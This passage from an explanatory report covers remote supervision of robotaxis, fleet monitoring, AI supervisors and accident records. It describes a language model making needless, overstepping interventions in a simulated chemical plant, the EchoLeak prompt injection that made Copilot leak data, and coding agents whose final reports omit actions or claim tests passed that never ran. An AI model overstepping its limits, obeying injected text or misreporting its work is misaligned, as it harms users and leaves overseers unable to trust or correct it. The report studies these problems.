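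Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the backlog, it began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures.

The update uses the fact that many of the requests had the same cause. If the software already has a record of a district-wide power outage, it has less need to send a separate question about each light. An assistant who knows about the outage can also answer faster, since they don't have to work out why a light is dark.

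Fewer requests also mean fewer checks by a person. How much this matters depends on how often an assistant would have stopped a car from crossing when it shouldn't, and Waymo hasn't given that figure in its account. A person's answer can also be wrong, as happened in the school bus incident in Austin three weeks later.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* about several possible causes, including a loss of wireless communications, cars that rejected every suggestion they received, and a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Such a system could make delays grow beyond what a shortage of assistants would explain. Waymo's account of a backlog is consistent with this last possibility but does not confirm it.

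Smith also noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, the order in which assistants answer requests matters as well as their speed. If car A is blocking cars B and C, an assistant who helps B first can't get it moving. If A's request included "blocking two other cars", the company could put it at the front of the queue. The calculation with 800 cars treats every request as equally urgent, so it accounts for neither this problem nor the benefit of solving it.

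Because of the jams, Smith also questions whether such a car is really Level 4 on SAE International's scale. He thinks it is arguably Level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help when a human driver would not. A car that could pull out of the way by itself would need an answer less urgently, and a queue of such cars waiting for help would do less harm to everyone else.

### Watching a fleet for trouble

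People can monitor a small fleet and decide for themselves which vehicles need help, rather than wait for requests as Waymo's assistants do. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University studied this with 24 people, who watched simulated cars drive around a suburban area on a large screen. Each participant monitored three, five, seven and nine cars in separate 15-minute trials. They couldn't drive the cars, but could hand one over to an imaginary remote driver if they thought it was stuck.

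*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) reports that situation awareness was best with five cars and monitoring was best with five to seven. People who had only three tended to micromanage, handing over cars that didn't need it. The paper describes nine cars as a surge that people could handle for a while without a significant loss of performance, but a Coventry University press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), states that performance dropped considerably with nine. The trial lasted 15 minutes, so it doesn't show how people would cope with nine cars, or with five, over a whole shift.

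Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise ranged from two to 12, partly because researchers did not separate watching vehicles from fixing their problems. The Coventry study covers only watching. Someone who also had to fix problems would probably manage fewer than five to seven vehicles, since nobody would be watching the rest of the fleet during a fix.

Participants saw each car's video with a border that was green when the car was moving and red when it might be stuck. The border usually turned amber after 10 seconds at a standstill, which meant that the stop was expected to be temporary. A timer showed how long the car had been standing still, and a text message gave the reason, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights", and included a request if the car needed help.

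The text messages influenced people most. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) found that participants intervened 92% of the time when the car requested it and refrained 94% of the time when it didn't. These figures measure how often participants agreed with the car, which isn't quite the same as how often they were right. In some events designed to prompt an intervention, the car sent no request and stayed where it was after a light turned green, so some of the 94% may be cases in which people should have stepped in.

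Even a 6% rate of needless intervention can take up a lot of a remote driver's time, because most stops are harmless. Suppose a car needs help at 10 of every 100 stops and requests it at exactly those 10. Operators who behaved like the participants would make about nine useful handovers and five needless ones.

The longer a car stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the needless interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. The message gave the reason for the stop but no sign of progress, and one participant said they began to doubt, as time passed, that the stop was deliberate. Participants suggested adding updates or a view of the inside of the car. A second message after 30 seconds, such as "passenger still boarding", might prevent many of these interventions, although participants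 found too many messages distracting.

### Why a reassuring alert cuts both ways

Bogg and Birrell left the amber border out of one event in each trial, so that a car stood still for much longer than 10 seconds without the border changing color. Participants intervened significantly more often without this alert, both when an intervention was appropriate and when it wasn't. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the cars that needed help.

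The amber border apparently reassured people by showing that the car had detected the delay and predicted it would end, so they felt less pressure to act. When the border failed to change, they had to consider that the car might not have detected the problem at all.

Reassurance can save time or waste it, depending on whether it is correct. Suppose that 20 of 100 long stops need help. Without the alert, an operator steps in at 18 of those 20 and at 24 of the 80 harmless stops. With the alert, the operator steps in at 15 of the 20 and 8 of the 80. The alert prevents 16 needless interventions but leaves three more cars without help. It is worthwhile only if missing a stop that needs help is no more than about five times as bad as a needless intervention. That may be true for a delivery robot on an empty pavement, but it is much less likely for a car stopped on a railway crossing.

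The experiment may exaggerate the effect. In the events without an alert, the border presumably stayed green, which participants had learned meant the car was moving. The video and the timer showed that it wasn't, so participants may have been reacting to a plainly wrong display as well as to the lack of reassurance. Each participant also saw only four of these events.

Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car send a confirming message when everything is going as expected and no message when it is unsure. A broken connection then also prompts the operator to look. But the operator has to notice that a message is missing, which is harder with nine cars than with one. The method also doesn't help with silent failures. A car that wrongly classifies a blocked road as a short traffic queue will send the confirming message, and the operator will be slower to help than if it had sent nothing.

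### What companies disclose about staffing

Companies that run driverless vehicles know how often the vehicles need help but keep the figures confidential. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported that Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox had all refused to disclose them. Markey had urged NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants and was working on legislation when his office released the report on March 31, 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

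The report does compare network delays. The average one-way delay ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. These figures cover transmission but not the wait for a free assistant. In the example with 800 cars, the average response took nearly 700 times as long as a 150-millisecond transmission, so queue length would matter far more than network quality.

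Several companies described what happens when no assistant responds or when too many vehicles need one. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a missing answer should not affect the safety of Aurora's driverless trucks, because they would carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox replied that it monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more of them, moves sessions to another center or offers fewer robotaxis. With fewer robotaxis, the company provides fewer rides but limits how many more cars can join the queue for assistance.

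Waymo has disclosed more about staffing than the others. In February 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Waymo has expanded since then, from six US cities to 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

The figure of 43 is also not Waymo's fan-out, because some of the 3,000 vehicles are parked or charging at any given moment and the 70 assistants include a team that deals with collisions and the police. It doesn't conflict with the Coventry result of five to seven, since Waymo's assistants don't have to watch cars that haven't requested anything.

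The staffing figures leave open how much the cars depend on people. If every request took 30 seconds and all 70 assistants worked without a pause, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, so its cars could have received anywhere from almost no answers to about 3.5 per ride. Only the number of requests would narrow this range, and Waymo considers that number a trade secret.

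Waymo also writes in its reply that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant responds, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. But an average of a few seconds can still include rare long waits, and the letter, written two months after the San Francisco outage, gives no worst-case time.

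Questions that cars resolve on their own can also waste an assistant's time. An assistant may have spent 10 seconds studying a scene when the car drives on without the answer. A company could avoid some of this by having cars wait briefly before requesting help, but cars that do need help would then get it slightly later.

Motional's vehicles send a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. This should save time on planning and on giving instructions, two of the four parts of interaction effort. It may also make people more likely to accept a bad plan, as happened with pilots who received inaccurate commands. Motional reports that requests for help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, which it attributes to better software. It hasn't published the total number of interactions,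 so the number of these requests may have fallen by more or less than their share did.

Tesla allows its remote operators to drive a car directly, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort. An operator who is driving one car can't help another, so even a few of these cases would take a lot of staff time.

The way companies assess their assistants also affects how carefully the assistants answer. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time, and suspends their certification after a mistake until they have had more training. Motional looks at whether an interaction succeeded and how long it took to connect and resolve the request. Measuring time is reasonable when cars are waiting in traffic, but supervisors usually notice a slow answer at once and may discover a wrong one only if they review the case. A company that wants careful answers therefore has to check a sample of the quick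 ones.

### The price of caution

A company can also have an AI model handle problems first and hand over to a person only when necessary. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested this in the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Ordinary controllers kept pressures, temperatures and levels near their targets. A language model could adjust those targets, switch on additional control loops, start a prepared procedure, shut the plant down or do nothing. Other software checked each action before it took effect.

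The models prevented nearly all of the emergency shutdowns that happened under the basic controllers alone, but they also intervened when they didn't need to. They did so despite instructions to show restraint and an accurate forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. In 60 runs, the plant would have stayed within its limits for 48 hours without help, but the models intervened in 40 of them. One of these interventions caused an emergency shutdown.

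Alhazmi therefore proposes a gate that blocks the model from acting whenever the forecast without intervention stays within safe limits. In a preliminary test of a cautious gate, the plant ran without an operator in charge for 41% of the time on average, down from 100%. At that rate, an operator would be in charge for about 28 hours out of 48.

The effect on fan-out could be severe. If the plant needed an operator's full attention 59% of the time, one person could look after at most 1/0.59 = 1.7 plants. In another version, without the gate, Alhazmi used a forecast that didn't account for the current disturbance, and the share fell only to 0.845. By the same calculation, one person could then look after about six plants, as long as no two needed help at once.

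The test covered four scenarios with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and no human operators took part. The drop in coverage measures how much staff time the gate would take, but not how many accidents it would prevent. Existing technology might also make that extra staff time unnecessary. In the main experiment, conventional advanced control kept the plant running in all 39 runs with no needless interventions, and it produced more than any of the AI models.

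The arithmetic also assumes that a handover takes all of an operator's attention, but a plant that is stable while it waits for a decision may need very little. If the message is "pressure steady, approve a 25% cut in production?", the operator may need a minute to check the trend and answer. If the system just hands over control, the operator has to work out what state the plant is in and then keep watching it. So the same cautious gate could require very different numbers of staff depending on what the system passes on. Conformal prediction can help decide when a system should ask, but it doesn't ensure that an operator will be available to answer.

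Giving the supervisor better information may reduce the need for help. In an early version of Alhazmi's simulation, the AI supervisor received the target for the product's composition and the measured value as separate numbers. When the target changed in one scenario, the AI supervisor did nothing, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points from the new target. Alhazmi then added the difference between the two numbers to the summary. The AI supervisor switched on the right controls in all three runs of that scenario, and the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

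A person might have noticed the gap without seeing the difference displayed, especially with only one plant to watch. With six plants, the operator would have to do the subtraction for every target on every screen and could easily miss a deviation. Control-room designers can display the difference with little effort, and they can test whether it helps by counting how many deviations operators catch as the number of plants increases.

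## Records that let investigators reconstruct an accident

Investigators have time to study detailed records of an accident, but a machine must have stored them. The best source is usually an event log, which a system records automatically as things happen. An AI agent's later account of its own work is weaker evidence because the agent may leave something out or get it wrong.

### Six questions for an audit

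To reconstruct an accident with a supervised system, investigators need answers to six questions, and each answer comes from a different record.

| Question | Record that can answer it | What a thinner record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what was in control? | Times at which the automation switched on and off, with separate entries for steering, speed and braking | "Engaged" may be true of the steering while the driver sets the speed |
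| What did the system perceive? | Sensor data and the software's classifications | Sensor data alone show what was there, not how the software interpreted it |
| How competent did it estimate itself to be? | Confidence scores, failed checks and the thresholds in force | A score without its threshold doesn't show whether the system should have asked for help |
| What did the supervisor see and hear, and when? | A timed copy of the screen and sounds | An entry that the system sent a message doesn't show that anyone could see it |
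| What did the supervisor answer? | Each input, its time and what the system did with it | The answer alone doesn't show whether the system followed it |
| Which software was running? | Version numbers for the software, model, map and settings | Investigators may test a version that behaves differently |

In the Austin school bus incident, for example, outsiders know what the assistant answered but not what was on the assistant's screen.

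The records also need a common clock. Suppose the remote center's clock is two seconds ahead of the car's. If the assistant answers at 7:55:09 by the car's clock and the car starts moving at 7:55:10, the center will log the answer at 7:55:11, and the car will seem to have moved without waiting for it.

### What cars record

Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. The US rule has long required EDRs to take readings twice a second for the five seconds before a crash, covering the car's speed, the accelerator's position and whether the driver was braking. EDRs also store the state of the seat belts and air bags, and how sharply the car's speed changed. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the period before the crash to 20 seconds and raises the rate to ten readings a second in later models. A car at 60 mph travels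 about 13 meters between readings under the old rule and less than 3 under the new one.

Engineers developed EDRs mainly to study how crashes injure people and how well air bags work. The US rule doesn't require a recorder to store whether automated steering was on or what the cameras detected. It requires a recorder to save data only if an air bag inflates or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits a 70-kilogram pedestrian at 60 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h, so a fatal crash may leave no EDR record.

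For cars with automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157 requires a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving. It stores a dated entry each time the automation switches on or off, requests a takeover, begins an emergency or minimum-risk maneuver, or detects a collision or severe failure. When the automation switches off, the entry also gives the reason, such as the driver steering or braking. Investigators must be able to tell which software version was running, and the data must survive a severe crash.

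This recorder is good at showing whether the driver or the system was in control at a given second. It doesn't have to store camera images, classifications or confidence scores. Because the regulation prescribes the form and timing of a takeover request, investigators can work out roughly what the driver could see and hear, but not whether the driver noticed it.

Regulation 157 doesn't cover Level 2 cars, whose drivers must watch the road at all times, and the United States doesn't apply it. So when a Tesla crashes in Florida or Texas, most of the evidence about its driving software comes from data that Tesla chose to collect.

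Manufacturers can't keep all the video a car records. Eight cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second generate 18 gigabytes an hour, while the 30 seconds around a crash take up only 150 megabytes. Saving only those 30 seconds makes sense, but then the software has to recognize that something worth saving has happened. If a car wrongly classifies a blocked lane as open and another driver swerves out of the way, nothing may trigger the recorder. Silent failures that end in a near miss are therefore especially likely to leave no detailed record.

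### A black box for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and the relevant internal state of its software. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots, such as machines that help people at home. The standard covers sensor data, commands to the motors and the robot's control decisions.

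Recording the software's decisions can greatly narrow the search for a fault. Suppose the owner of a care robot falls in the kitchen and lies there for an hour while the robot patrols the hall. Motor data would show only that the robot kept moving. If the black box also stored a shout from the kitchen and the software's decision to treat it as television noise, engineers would know which part to fix.

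The recorder still wouldn't show why the owner fell. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, by Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, describes accident investigation as a human process in which people interpret recorder data alongside witness testimony and forensic evidence. Two of its co-authors, Winfield and Jirotka, had already stressed that a black box needs an investigation process around it. Falco and colleagues add that social robotics lacked both a standard black box and such a process. They want recorders to cover near misses as well as accidents.

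An ethical black box also has two problems that a manufacturer would have to deal with separately. If a care worker supervises the robot from an office, the robot can record the worker's commands but not what was on the worker's screen. A microphone that records a call for help also records private conversations, so someone has to decide how long to keep the recordings and who may listen to them.

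IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, came from a working group that Winfield chaired. It describes levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: accident investigators, users, the general public, safety certifiers, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A robot might reach a high level for users because it can answer questions about what it just did, but a low level for investigators because it stores almost nothing.

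A hospital could use the scale to specify what it wants from a robot's manufacturer. IEEE 7001 provides a way to set and measure requirements, but it doesn't record data or establish which level a particular robot needs.

### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent should be easier to record than a robot because it handles text at almost every step. Besides a language model, the agent includes software, known as scaffolding, that assembles the model's inputs, filters its outputs and connects it to tools such as a web browser or a database. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers log the inputs and outputs of each component.

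Suppose, for example, that a customer-service agent normally looks up a customer's past orders before it gives advice. The order system limits how many requests it accepts, and when the agent exceeds that limit, it gives generic advice instead. The order system's error messages would show that the model never received the orders, but someone who read only the conversation might think the model had reasoned badly.

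Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from the agent's design, including its training and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available at the time. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and the term doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person. An incident usually has causes in more than one group.

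To find those causes, investigators need three kinds of information. Some of it is private or commercially sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in every incident report from what developers should keep for investigators who request it:

| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times |
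| System documentation | Exact model and system version, links to public documents, harmless settings | Training methods, test results and a log of changes, with access to the system itself in severe cases |
| Tool information | Which tools the agent had, their versions and what they allow | What the agent did with them, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

The state of a tool is easy to overlook. If an agent buys two laptops instead of one, its log may show a single correct click on "add to cart". Investigators would need a record of the cart's contents before the click to see that it already held a laptop.

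Activity logs can include the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working toward an answer. A false assumption in the trace can point investigators to a cause, although the trace doesn't always reflect the process that produced the action.

A flaw called EchoLeak shows how much outsiders miss without such logs. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public documents don't show whether the model treated the hidden commands as the user's or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The documents also don't describe the filters well enough for anyone outside Microsoft to judge the fix.

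Logs also have to be kept until investigators need them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have nothing stored. If an agent introduces a bug in March that first corrupts customers' bills in June, a 30-day log will have been deleted before anyone starts looking. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more severe, such as when agents handle money.

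In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that help run computer networks, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) tie audit requirements to an agent's authority, so that an agent that can change a network's settings needs a fuller record than one that only reads monitoring data. But they found that evidence about the agents' reliability and safeguards was strongest for reading and diagnosis, and much less complete for agents that make changes.

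### Logging and reporting duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition from street cameras. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

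For other systems, the provider has to work out which events matter. A recruitment system's log might include every score but not how the recruiter's screen displayed it. If the screen showed a score of 51 in green and 49 in red, an investigator who saw only the numbers would struggle to understand why the recruiter treated two similar candidates so differently.

Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty. Six months of logs would be enough to investigate the billing bug, but not a pattern of unfair hiring that takes a year to become visible.

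Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities once they establish that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. It falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete first report.

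The provider then has to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This matters for software because the natural response to a dangerous bug is to install a fix, which can erase the version that failed.

Articles 12 and 19 share the delayed starting dates of the Act's other high-risk requirements. Article 73 covers the same class of systems.

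### The crash in Katy, Texas

At about 8:03 p.m. on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through an intersection where its street ended and hit a house in Katy, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said the car had been in self-driving mode, but Tesla said he had overridden it.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) reports that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. A log that recorded only whether self-driving was on or off would have left out the most important fact about the crash, which is that the driver had overridden the system.

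The records are less clear about the steering. According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the steering wheel turned right as the car sped up, but the article doesn't specify whether the driver or the software turned it.

The documents also state that the accelerator was fully down within six seconds, that the driver never pressed the brake and that the car had no mechanical fault. Even this precise record fits several explanations. The driver may have pressed the accelerator on purpose. He may have meant to brake, hit the wrong pedal and pushed harder as the car sped up. Or he may have lost consciousness with his foot on the accelerator.

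Other evidence helps only a little. The driver told investigators that he had "passed out" and last remembered being on an earlier highway. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs, but people can faint for other reasons. His phone showed searches for "Tesla FSD too timid" and similar phrases. The searches might explain why he would press the accelerator, but not why he would keep it down while heading for a house. A recording of his face could show whether his eyes were open, but neither the NTSB's account nor ABC7 Chicago mentions one.

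Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, and the victim's family sued both him and Tesla. By mid-July, he had not entered a plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB's preliminary account, dated July 15, doesn't give a probable cause.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Texas investigators had the car's crash data within two weeks. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* waited more than five years for theirs.

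On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, used court records and interviews to trace what happened to the data:

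1. Immediately after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", which showed what its cameras had detected.
2. Tesla's server confirmed that it had the snapshot, and the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion.
3. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center. A technician gave him a drive of data and told him that it was corrupted.
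4. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the snapshot.
5. In October 2024, a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the key data within minutes in a copy of the car's memory, along with the server's confirmation.

Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. But a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken action to delete the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied any impropriety. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

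Tesla normally finds a snapshot by searching an index for the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip, according to an April 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Outsiders can't run that search, so they depend on Tesla to run it and report the result honestly and competently.

The car's copy of the snapshot was also fragile. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, but the plaintiffs' forensic expert warned that this would start automatic processes, possibly including software updates, that could put the snapshot at risk. The hacker worked from a duplicate instead.

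The data the jury finally saw showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, and had planned a path straight through the Tahoe. The plaintiffs' lawyer used the data to argue that Autopilot had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer argued from the same data that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching.

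At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in 1.3. An alert at either point would have left less time than drivers in Kunze and colleagues' simulator needed just to begin responding. This weakens the argument that a warning based on those detections would have prevented the crash, but not the argument that the car should have braked or that Autopilot should not have been available on that road. It doesn't weaken Tesla's argument either, because an attentive driver could probably have seen the stop sign and the reflectors at the end of the road from farther away.

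A second set of records showed how the car had warned McGee. Autopilot sounded warnings when he seemed inattentive and shut itself off, in a "strikeout", if he ignored them. He could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that he had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla (2025) said in its post-trial motion that McGee knew the car would not stop for a stop sign.

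These records, which the car generated, are strong evidence that McGee knew he had to pay attention. They are also evidence that the warnings weren't changing his behavior. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer lockout after a strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and the court left the question to the jury.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The company had to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, as Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reported. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla had argued, among other things, that the jury should not have heard the evidence about how the company handled the data.

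Tesla has appealed the verdict, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber supports Tesla. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia do too, and that they want the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

### From sequence to cause

A log records the order of events. To establish a cause, investigators also need to know what would have happened if something had been different.

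With software, investigators can sometimes run the event again. Suppose an agent leaked a confidential file after reading an email with hidden instructions. Investigators could give the same agent the same task 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. If it leaks the file in 70 of the runs with the email and in none of the others, the email was very probably a cause. A single rerun would be much less informative, because a language model's output is partly random.

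Rerunning an incident as a test requires the same model version, settings and tool responses as the original. If the developer has retired the model, or a website the agent visited has changed, the result may differ for reasons unrelated to the incident. Ezell and colleagues include this kind of information in their proposal partly so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

Investigators can't rerun a person's decision. If a log shows a warning at 10:04:00 and the operator's response at 10:04:09, the operator may have taken nine seconds because they were looking elsewhere, didn't understand the message or were dealing with another alarm. A copy of the screen helps investigators distinguish these possibilities, as does an interview held before the operator learns how the accident happened and starts to remember it differently.

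People can also edit a log afterwards. To make changes detectable, software can store each entry with a hash, which is a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow. The editor could recalculate all of these hashes to hide the change, so an outsider, such as a regulator or an insurer, needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. Hashes can't correct an entry that was wrong from the start or restore a deleted log.

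### Blame and the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people tend to blame the nearest human for an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. After the Tempe crash, for example, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber.

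One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was closed. But the light showed only whether the control system was signaling the valve to open. It is accurate to say that the operators failed to notice an open valve, but that sounds very different to someone who knows what the light meant.

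A record of what a supervisor was told can correct unfair blame, but it may be incomplete. At Three Mile Island, the alarm printer fell more than two hours behind and jammed at one point, losing some information.

The same kind of record can also make blame harsher. A modern event log on the *Royal Majesty* would have shown that the GPS receiver sounded an alarm and displayed the loss of its signal for more than a day. The second officer would have looked more careless than he does now. To judge him fairly, an investigator would also need to know how easy those warnings were to miss. A useful record of a warning includes how prominent it was and what else needed the person's attention.

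The general tendency Elish describes doesn't prove that any particular operator is innocent. In Texas, the data supported Tesla's statement that the driver had pressed the accelerator. But a manufacturer that holds the only complete record can publish the parts that count against the driver and withhold the rest, so the data can correct misplaced blame only if investigators can get it without relying on the company's goodwill.

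Investigators can then compare the supervisor with other people in the same position. The psychologist James Reason recommended a "substitution test", in which investigators consider whether a similarly qualified person might have made the same mistake in the same circumstances. With a good recording, they can run this test as an experiment. Waymo could show 50 trained assistants exactly what was on the screen when the car in Austin sent its question about the school bus. If only one of them answered "No", the original assistant probably made an unusual mistake. If 30 did, replacing that assistant would do little to prevent another mistake like it.

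## When an AI agent writes its own account

When the GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* lost its signal, it displayed a symbol that its designers had chosen for that condition. A coding agent has no fixed symbol for most of what can go wrong. The language model that does the work also writes the plan, the running commentary and the closing summary, so the explanation the supervisor reads comes from the process it describes. If the model has misread a file, its summary will probably repeat the mistake.

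The software around the model records each tool call, a single action such as reading a file or running a command, in an event log. Because the agent does not write this log, researchers can compare the agent's account of its work with a separate record of what it did.

### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions come from one product, Claude Code. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its self-report. A language model split the reports into separate claims. Text-matching rules, and a model where the rules failed, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches:

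omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim / all actions in the log)

Average omission was 90.6%, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

The method makes a high omission rate almost inevitable. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Each claim counts for at most one action, so four claims can cover no more than 7% of the actions. "Updated all twelve configuration files" would count as mentioning one edit and omitting eleven, although the reader learns about all twelve. However, the matching was lenient and probably counted some actions as mentioned when they weren't, which would lower the rate.

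The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. They compared this list with the log using a score that combines accuracy and completeness. The average was 0.20, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Length limits this score too. A reader who inferred four of 59 actions and made no mistakes would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13. The researchers also told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. An experienced developer adds these without thinking, knowing for instance that an agent usually opens a file before editing it.

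### Which omissions matter

A summary that listed all 59 actions would duplicate the log. The supervisor needs to read about an action if knowing about it would change what they do next.

Suppose an agent takes 59 actions. In 58 of them it reads or edits files as requested, and in one it deletes a folder unrelated to the task. A report that mentions only the deletion omits 98% of the log, while a report that mentions ten edits but not the deletion omits 83%. The second report scores better on how much of the log it covers, but it leaves out the one action the developer had to know about.

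The logs in the study contain 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder with everything in it. They make up 0.3% of all actions, so average omission would be nearly the same whether the reports mentioned all of them or none. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't give the share of these commands that the reports mentioned, though a supervisor would learn more from it than from the overall average.

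Supervisors also need to know which checks the agent skipped. Looking for log entries that the report omits won't reveal them, because a test that never ran has no entry in the log. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them.

Omissions in a report are also only a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove some of the agent's code. After accounting for session length, omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer did so.

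### When the work departs from the plan

In 2,646 of the sessions, the agent stated a plan that the researchers could compare with the log. On average, agents skipped 28% of their planned steps. Skipping a step can be sensible, for example if a file turns out not to need changing. Developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code after sessions that departed further from the plan.

The reports, however, tended to drift toward the plan as the work moved away from it. The researchers measured this with a "repair index":

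repair = share of the report's steps found in the plan − share found in the log

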